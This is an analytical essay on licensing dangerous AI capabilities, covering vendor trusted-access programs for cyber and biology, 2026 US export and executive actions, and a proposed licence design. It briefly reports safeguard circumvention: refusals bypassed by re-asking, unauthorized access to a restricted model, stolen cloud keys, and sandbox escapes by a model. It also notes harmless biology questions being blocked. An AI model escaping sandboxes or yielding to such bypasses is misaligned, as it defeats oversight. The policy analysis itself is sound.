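| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of expertise, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the lower tier blocks |
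| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Suppose an unaccredited firm with six employees tests the defenses of local hospitals. To get Red Team Access, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and either a recent client reference or a redacted test report. It can use Defense Access while Anthropic reviews the rest. Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so it must apply again before using the model for the hospitals.

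Applicants attest that they have security controls such as background checks and company-owned devices, much as chip exporters certify their own sales. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are banned in every tier.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's program for cybersecurity is called Daybreak Trusted Access. Daybreak Blue is open to adults and organizations doing defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for approved organizations that carry out advanced security tests. The strongest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI weighs the risk and the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and it warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

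OpenAI has narrowed the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, as its models have improved. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Daybreak Red reduces them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The reduced refusals are also off by default, so approved users have to turn them on. A similar default seems to have prevented many FBI searches.

Google started its Fairwind Program on September 2, 2026. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

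| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Google |
| Records of use | Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default; some customers are exempt | Approval does not exempt customers from data retention | Customers must track their employees' access and use |
| After a refusal | The applicant can reapply after seven days | No published appeal | No published appeal |
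| Published figures | Target review times and the size of the early partner group | No count of approvals | More than 650 partners |

None of the three companies publishes how many applications it received, refused or sent back for more evidence. Readers can calculate at least five different approval rates from the FISA court's reports, but none from the companies' pages. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, which does not show how many it actually admitted. None of the three companies describes a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

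The companies also sell what they license, so they earn money from each customer they approve. But they would suffer if a customer used the model in a serious attack, and they can see much of what customers do. Opioid distributors had the same interest in sales but much less information about how customers used the product.

A less obvious problem is that Anthropic competes with some of the firms that need its approval, because it has its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Rival security firms need Anthropic's approval for each product they want to build on the same model, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. That rule has a good safety reason, since those customers would otherwise get the capability without being vetted. But nobody outside Anthropic checks whether safety is the only reason.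 Axios describes the AI companies as a new center of power that helps decide which defenders can use the best tools. In April Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind in the medium term.

### Biology

Harmless requests are harder to separate from dangerous ones in biology than in cybersecurity, because ordinary patients and students ask about the same subjects as laboratory scientists. Fable 5 at first blocked many harmless questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, with far fewer interruptions for questions about symptoms or lab results. Drug schedules that ban a whole chemical family also cover harmless substances, but Anthropic fixed many of its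 mistakes within two months, far faster than most substances are removed from the schedules.

Professional biologists had to wait longer for access. Anthropic kept blocking professional biology and drug development on Fable while it worked with the US government on a separate access program, so researchers had to use the weaker Opus models. Organizations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

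OpenAI grants trusted access for biology research to organizations whose research fits their institutional mission. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who monitors insider threats. They must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion. OpenAI's most capable biology model has a separate application. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits it to approved business customers, with a special plan for academic labs at American universities. A lab at a foreign university would have to qualify as a business customer, so the academic plan doesn't cover every lab with a scientific need for the model.

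### The American government steps in

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

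Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that these included the company's own employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export powers of this kind. Anthropic said that officials were worried about a possible way around Fable's safeguards, that the problem was narrow, and that the company had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

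The government loosened the order in steps, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations in late June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company had worked with the government to address the risks. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, his department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to stronger cybersecurity safeguards and closer cooperation. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

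For almost three weeks, the Commerce Department acted as a licensing authority for AI models. The law it used exempts it from public comment and most court review, and it had published no test for what counted as safe enough. A drug company facing a refusal from the DEA would normally get written notice and the chance of a hearing.

The voluntary scheme in the June order is also hard to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized the framework in August but not published it. On September 29 the administration announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that the framework was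 still secret, that outsiders did not know which models it covered, and that it amounted to a de facto licensing system.

On paper, that description is too strong, because a developer can decline to take part and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release. The scheme looks more like a notice of intent, which lets a project go ahead unless the agency objects. But events in June showed that the government could object through export law. Developers have to take that into account when deciding whether to volunteer, which supports Ropes & Gray's (2026) description of the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

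Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. The regulator can refuse to accept a filing, so the requirement works as a licence. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The assessment mostly covers political and other forbidden content, so it offers little evidence on how to license hacking or biological capabilities.

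### Live facial recognition in Europe

The EU's AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition, and other remote identification by body features, in places open to the public. This ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Article 5 allows three purposes, and only where the use is strictly necessary:

1. finding victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people
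2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
3. locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, and a country can choose to allow only some. Before using a system, police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In urgent cases, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, half the time that American officers get for an emergency wiretap. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the results. Police must also notify the national data protection authority of each use,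 and the European Commission must publish yearly totals.

Adding a crime to the list takes a new EU law, so the list can't easily grow. The "strictly necessary" requirement is more likely to loosen, as the necessity test for wiretaps did, because here too only the police appear before the judge. The definition of "live" includes short delays so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. But searches of older recordings fall under weaker rules, which generally let police start a search and seek approval within 48 hours.

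Few countries have tested the exceptions. The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 police in Frankfurt began live searches near the main railway station, mainly for missing people, trafficking victims and people who posed a terrorist threat. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, even though attending was only a petty offense and therefore far outside the EU's list. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the Act, but that depended partly on whether the Hungarian system counted as live. Ireland and Denmark are largely exempt from this part of the Act because of older treaty opt-outs on police cooperation.

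### Bills, registration and reporting

New York and California require AI developers to disclose safety information, but neither state has a licensing regime, because no official decides whether a model may be released. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, makes the largest developers register with a state office, publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's law of September 2025 requires developers to publish plans and to report incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties could still supply the information that a licensing authority would need, which the pesticide and opioid regimes often lacked.

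The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to a licence. It would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Before deploying these models, developers would have to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy, though they would not have to pass it, or pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill is less demanding than the full licensing regime under an independent body that the same senators proposed in 2023.

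Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the act would ban superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article's main objection is that the ban would criminalize some of today's AI. Drug law had the same problem, because a definition broad enough to cover close substitutes also covered useful drugs.

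### Should governments license AI?

Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the best-known case for regulating the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that these models pose three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and abilities spread quickly once a model is copied, stolen or published. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly including a licence to deploy the most capable models. A licence has an advantage over later punishment because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

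About a month before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They said that training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so the government would have to police more and more developers, including foreign ones. Licences would also protect the largest companies, and if everyone then depended on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone. Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), added that a licensing office would need agreed safety tests, which did not exist, and expert staff, whom the industry could hire away with higher pay.

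Supporters have since adjusted their proposals. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with broad principles and close supervision, and writing detailed rules as regulators learn. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the few companies that spend the most on AI research instead of individual models. This would spare small developers but could miss a small company with a dangerous model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

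The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Companies have shown that they can vet users at scale, at least when the test is whether someone works in security. But Kapoor and Narayanan were writing mainly about licensing developers. Vetting users also works only while the model runs on the company's own computers, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) therefore recommends strengthening society's defenses instead of trying to keep capabilities scarce.

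The companies partly agree. Anthropic expected in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, and Flynn describes early access as a way to give defenders time to adapt. Suppose defenders have 1,000 serious flaws to fix and can fix 150 a month. If an equally capable open model arrives after six months, 100 flaws remain, compared with 700 if it arrives after two. A licence that can't last may therefore still be worth having if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

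The worry about large companies also has some support. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its secret framework mostly to big companies and largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. But the preview happened without a licensing law, so it is an argument against secrecy more than against licensing.

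The June order is the best evidence for Guha and colleagues, since the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was and had no agreed test to settle it. It is also the best evidence for their opponents, because officials who were alarmed about a model acted even without a licensing system. They used a law written for other purposes, with fewer protections for the developer than a licensing statute would probably have offered. The practical choice in the United States may therefore be between a licence with published rules and improvised orders without them.

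The evidence supports publishing the criteria for a licence before refusing anyone under them, and giving each refused applicant written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the licensing authority. If the authority also sells the licensed product or competes with applicants, an outside body should review a sample of its decisions. If others will soon be able to offer the same thing without a licence, the authority should plan its response from the start.

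## Designing a licence for a dangerous AI capability

Suppose a legislature bans unlicensed use of a powerful AI model to find and exploit software flaws, and sets up a public office to grant licences. The developer runs the model on its own computers, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do, so users send it requests and never hold a copy. One applicant is a security firm with 50 testers who look for weaknesses in the control systems of water utilities. Many of their requests would look the same as an attacker's, so the office has to judge who is asking and whose systems they want to test.

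### What the ban covers

The office would do better to decide which models to cover by testing what each can do with its safeguards off. If it listed models by name, it would always be behind new models, as the DEA was with synthetic cannabinoids. If it covered every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer could aim just under that limit, as Nvidia did with its chips.

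Governments already run such tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 computers in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, reports that the most capable models completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did so in one of ten.

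A ban on models that succeed at least five times in ten would not cover Kimi K3, but a ban on models that succeed even once would. One success is the safer threshold, because an attacker can keep trying and only has to get in once. It also covers more models whose users mean no harm, which is tolerable only if the ban applies to a few uses of a model. Ordinary programming, code review and repairs to known flaws should need no licence.

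The developer's filters will still block some harmless work. Anyone affected, including students and volunteers with no commercial interest, should be able to ask the office to narrow the ban. The office should have to answer within 30 days, because requests like this can otherwise take very long to resolve. The first petition to reschedule cannabis took almost 22 years.

### What an applicant must show

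The office should ask for things it can check, unlike the predictions that satisfy the necessity test for wiretaps. The water firm would have to supply:

1. proof of its identity and business registration
2. a purpose from a closed list, such as repairing its own software or testing a system with the owner's written consent
3. examples of legitimate tasks that an unlicensed model refused, which a reviewer can run again
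4. evidence that its testers log in with physical security keys, and that any access keys its software uses expire within days

Anthropic already asks companies that test their own systems to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. The office would still have only the applicant's word for this, just as the court had only the FBI's word in the Carter Page case. So the office should call a random sample of water utilities and ask whether they agreed to the tests.

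A hospital that only wants to check whether a reported flaw affects its own machines should face much lighter licence conditions than a firm that breaks into live systems. The rules for buprenorphine and oxycodone did the reverse, placing stricter conditions on buprenorphine, the less dangerous drug.

### Who decides

The developer knows the model best, but it sells the access and may compete with some of the applicants. A public office has neither conflict of interest, but it will have fewer experts. The developer could reasonably grant the lowest tier of licence under published rules, while the office decides on all higher tiers and rechecks a sample of the developer's decisions. For the riskiest applications, one member of the office's staff should argue against approval. That person should have the right to contact the applicant's clients, because the FISA court's outside advocates could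 do little about facts they never saw.

The office should also review applications quickly. Some scientists waited more than a year for a DEA registration, and Anthropic says that high demand is delaying reviews for Red Team Access, its middle tier. While qualified applicants wait, the office should give them the lower tier, as Anthropic does. Applicants for the lowest tier could start automatically if nobody objects by a deadline, but a missed deadline should never give anyone a licence to attack live systems.

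### One licence, many users

Under Biber and Ruhl's rule of thumb, people should have blanket permission to check reported flaws on their own machines, but should need an individual licence to break into a utility's control system. The water firm should therefore need separate approval for each client.

Even an individual licence contains a blanket permission, because the office reviews the firm and the firm then chooses the users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 organizations apply in a year and 1% of them, or four, mean harm. The office catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 396. On average, it grants about 377 licences a year, including 0.4 to harmful applicants, or two every five years, and refuses about 20 honest applicants.

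Now suppose each licence covers 50 users, and each year one user in 1,000 loses control of an account to an intruder or misuses it. The 377 licences cover 18,850 users, so there are about 19 such cases a year. A perfect review of applicants would prevent the 0.4 harmful licences but would barely reduce the 19 cases of account takeover or misuse.

| Users per licence | Share of accounts misused each year | Users | Misuses a year |
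|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 18,850 | 19 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,770 | 4 |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 18,850 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,770 | 0.4 |

Both assumptions must improve before the number of misuses falls to the number of harmful applicants who pass screening. So once the office screens applicants reasonably well, limiting users and protecting accounts will usually do more good than stricter screening.

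A criminal who obtains a licence can do more damage than one misused account, however, because he controls all 50 accounts and no colleague will report him. On the first row's numbers, harmful licence holders do more total harm than misused accounts if each does more than about 47 times as much damage as one misused account (19 divided by 0.4), which is quite possible with 50 accounts. Screening is still necessary, because without it there would be four harmful licence holders a year.

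The 90% catch rate also holds only if each harmful applicant applies once. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If a harmful applicant applies ten times and each review independently has a 90% chance of catching him, he has a 65% chance of getting a licence, and 2.6 of the four would end up with licences instead of 0.4. The true figure would be lower because real reviews aren't independent, since a reviewer may remember the name. The remedy is to show reviewers every earlier application, as police must do when they apply for a wiretap.

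Nobody outside the companies knows the real rate of misuse, but outsiders have gained access to a restricted model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a few members of a private online chat reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked details of the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security chief at another firm, thought that thousands of people at about 40 partner companies probably already had access. Better vetting of applicants would not have stopped a leak through a contractor, so the security conditions have to bind the developer and its suppliers as well as the applicants.

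Stolen access keys are a more ordinary route. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes attackers who used a leaked key to an Amazon cloud account to subscribe to AI models and run up charges on it. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity program to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, and those who don't comply go back to standard access (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in its lowest tier on December 15. In the calculation, cutting the misuse rate tenfold prevents about 17 misuses a year without refusing anyone, though a small firm has to buy the devices.

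### Emergencies

Suppose attackers are using a newly discovered flaw to shut down water pumps, and a utility without a licence needs the model today. The office could grant the utility 14 days' access for its own systems only, renewable once. After that, the utility would have to submit an ordinary application. Without a fixed limit, the office might keep renewing the access, as the EPA did with the peanut fungicide.

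The trigger for emergency access should be outside the applicant's control, like the British virus forecast for sugar beet. A government cybersecurity agency could publish a list of flaws under active attack, and emergency access would be available only for those. Everyone who uses emergency access should go on a register, so that the office can move them to ordinary licences later. The DEA had no such register when it wanted to end its pandemic suspension of the in-person rule.

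### Volume

A cap on users helps but is not enough, because one user can run many AI agents. In AISI's simulated network, a single attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) and cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. An intruder who took over an account with a monthly budget of $8,500 could make about 100 attempts. The office should also cap the tokens each licence holder may use for hacking work and the number of outside systems each holder may target.

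It should also cap the total across all holders. The cap could start from the number of systems whose owners have signed consent forms, and should not follow past sales, as the oxycodone quota largely did. The office should return unused allowance to a common pool every few months, because legitimate demand can jump. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, each of which may need further work.

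In Anthropic's developer console, if an organization in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user cap, the whole organization loses the special access until it is back within the cap. Nobody has to notice the excess and open a case, as the DEA had to do with the pharmacy in Kermit. Regulators of physical goods could not easily copy this kind of enforcement.

### Supervision

The developer can read the requests, so the office should require it to keep records of them for a fixed period, have people review the requests that automatic filters flag, and send the office each holder's totals every day. Anthropic exempts some customers from data retention, which protects their secrets, but under such an exemption the office could not find out afterwards what those customers had done. A customer that needs that much secrecy should at least keep the records itself, where an inspector can read them.

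The office should be able to suspend a licence at once and hold a hearing within a week. Anthropic's terms let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations, which is fast but gives honest customers little protection.

OpenAI requires its approved customers to cover claims from third parties if anyone uses their login credentials in breach of the program's terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. This gives customers a reason to guard their accounts, but it also shifts the cost of misuse from OpenAI, which chose the customers, to the customers themselves, and a six-person firm cannot pay for the damage from a serious attack. A licensing statute should leave part of the liability with the developer, which otherwise has little to lose from approving too many customers.

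### Appeals and independence

A refused applicant should get written reasons and one appeal to someone outside the office. Approvals should be open to appeal too, because in chip exports nobody outside the government could challenge one. Obvious candidates to bring these appeals include a cybersecurity agency and the maker of any software the applicant wants to attack.

The chip licences also support naming each recipient soon after approval. For hacking tools, though, publishing the names would show thieves which firms to target. The office could publish the numbers immediately, give the names to a legislative committee in confidence, and make them public when a licence ends.

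The licensing office should be outside any department that promotes the AI industry, and it should charge the same fee whether it grants or refuses a licence. When a minister or senior official overrules the reviewers, the office should send the legislature the reasons in writing. These rules follow from the Commerce Department's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips.

### Expiry

Each licence should last a year at most and name the model versions it covers. Under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes the company's most capable models "and new models moving forward", so a customer can gain more powerful capabilities without applying again. This saves customers from reapplying every few months. A compromise would let a licence carry over to a new version unless the new model scores much higher on the office's tests.

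To renew, the water firm should have to show what it did with the access, which utilities still want its tests, and which tasks it still can't do with an unlicensed model. Users of methyl bromide had to justify their use this way every year. Reviewing 377 renewals at ten hours each would take 3,770 hours, about a year's work for two full-time staff. If the firm loses its licence, it should stop taking new clients immediately and have 30 days to finish the tests it has begun.

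### Signs of drift to publish

An exception can widen while every single decision looks reasonable, so the office should publish a few figures every three months.

| Figure | Warning sign | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Users and tokens per licence, with the largest holders shown separately | The total rises much faster than the number of licences | Oxycodone pills per pharmacy |
| Emergency permissions, by applicant and flaw | The same applicant returns for the same reason | Florida's citrus insecticide |
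| Purposes on the closed list, with the date of each addition | The list grows while nobody removes anything | Crimes that justify a wiretap |
| Applications granted as filed, changed, sent back, withdrawn and refused | Changes and refusals fall while applications rise | The FISA court's two sets of figures |
| Renewals granted without new evidence | The share rises | The EPA's short renewal form |

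Each of these can have an innocent cause. Fewer refusals may mean that applicants have learned the rules, and more emergencies may mean that attackers are busier. The office should therefore set a threshold for each figure in advance, and if a figure crosses its threshold, the office should have to explain the change publicly within a month. It should also list any use that its count leaves out, since the FBI's official total omitted searches run by its filtering tool.

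### Where the older regimes are a poor guide

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can use them indefinitely and anyone can copy them, whereas a stolen bottle of oxycodone runs out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Caps, registers and suspension all depend on the developer running the model itself. While it does, they work better than they did for drugs, because the developer can cut off an account in seconds and the DEA cannot recall a pill. The security of the developer's computers therefore matters more than any condition on users.

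Free substitutes also arrive quickly. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models, those with published weights, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap using a different index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model released in November matched Anthropic's restricted model from June on three new simulated networks. The gap is wider for some tasks. CAISI asked models to write attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and the earlier Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

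A licence that lasts a year will thus probably outlast the advantage it protects. Open models can be cheaper as well. AISI put the cost of an attempt on its simulated network at about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker who was refused would switch to one of them. As with encryption, the office should release a model from the ban once anyone can download its equal. But foreign encryption had caught up with the best American products, while the best closed models keep improving, so the office should review the list every six months, dropping the models that open ones have matched and keeping the ban on the newer ones.

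Capabilities also change while a licence is in force, whereas hydrocodone is no stronger now than when the DEA rescheduled it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one long hacking test at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it within a few months, and Kimi K3 followed. New versions can also become safer in some respects. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the November version of Mythos found more flaws but broke out of its isolated test environments less often. A fixed yearly review will miss changes like these, so the licence should name the versions it covers. The older lesson that officials should widen an exception only by an open decision still holds, and it matters more when a software update can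 widen the exception.

Nobody can measure an AI capability as precisely as chemists can identify a molecule. AISI's simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path that its builders deliberately left open, so success there overstates what a model could do to a well-defended company. But AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for the tests. A numerical threshold, which worked well for the length of wiretaps, is therefore less dependable here. The office should use several tests and keep some of them secret so that developers can't train for them. If it suspects that a model is more dangerous than its scores suggest, it could publish its reasons and cover that model for 90 days. The coverage would then end unless new tests confirmed the suspicion. The pesticide rule about due dates for missing studies would work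 here almost unchanged.

Expertise may be the hardest problem. Few people can build or interpret these tests, and many of them work for the companies that would be applying. Even the British and American institutes together could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how its developer, Moonshot, hosted it. The office might have nobody to do the testing if it refused to hire from the industry, but hiring freely would risk the capture that critics of licensing predict. It could share testers with other governments and bar testers from working for an applicant for a year or two after they leave. Written reasons and random checks are easier to preserve, since reviewing a sample of decisions takes far fewer experts than making all of them.

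### If the licence is for training or releasing a model

| | Using a hosted model | Training a model | Publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Hundreds of organizations or more | A few developers | A few developers |
| Evidence available | Identity, purpose, clients | Plans and earlier models | Tests of the finished model |
| Main danger | Misused accounts | Stolen weights or misuse inside the company | Misuse by anyone, permanently |
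| Can the office undo a mistake? | Yes, within minutes | It can stop the training, but the partly trained model still exists | No |

With only a few developers, the office can review each training project and does not need to grant blanket permission. But it must decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, much as the EPA did when it registered new pesticides before it had all the studies. It could approve training in stages, with tests at fixed points and an automatic stop if a test is late or the model crosses a threshold.

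Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers hold licences and each has a 1% chance a year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is about 10% in a year and 39% over five years. One theft would matter far more than one misused account, so most of the licence conditions should concern the developer's security. Each additional licence also adds to the risk of theft, which is a reason to grant fewer, but granting fewer would add to the worry that licensing protects the largest companies.

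Most of the licence's design stops working once the model's weights are published, so the decision whether to allow publication matters most. Before making it, the office should test the model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

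A developer can also weaken the ability itself, which should be harder to reverse than trained refusals. Moonshot said in October that it had done this to Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI found this model equal to Anthropic's June model, so either the reduction was modest or the original was stronger still. The office should therefore rely on its own tests of the final weights.

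Above the threshold, a presumption of denial makes sense because a wrong approval, unlike a wrong refusal, is permanent. Its drawback is the loss of open models, which let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and let researchers study how a model works. The office could limit this loss by approving release automatically once an equally capable model is public, or after defenders have had a fixed period of access to fix the flaws the model can find. The office would have no power over developers in other countries, so a refusal would delay public access to such a model only by the months it takes a foreign company to publish one as good.
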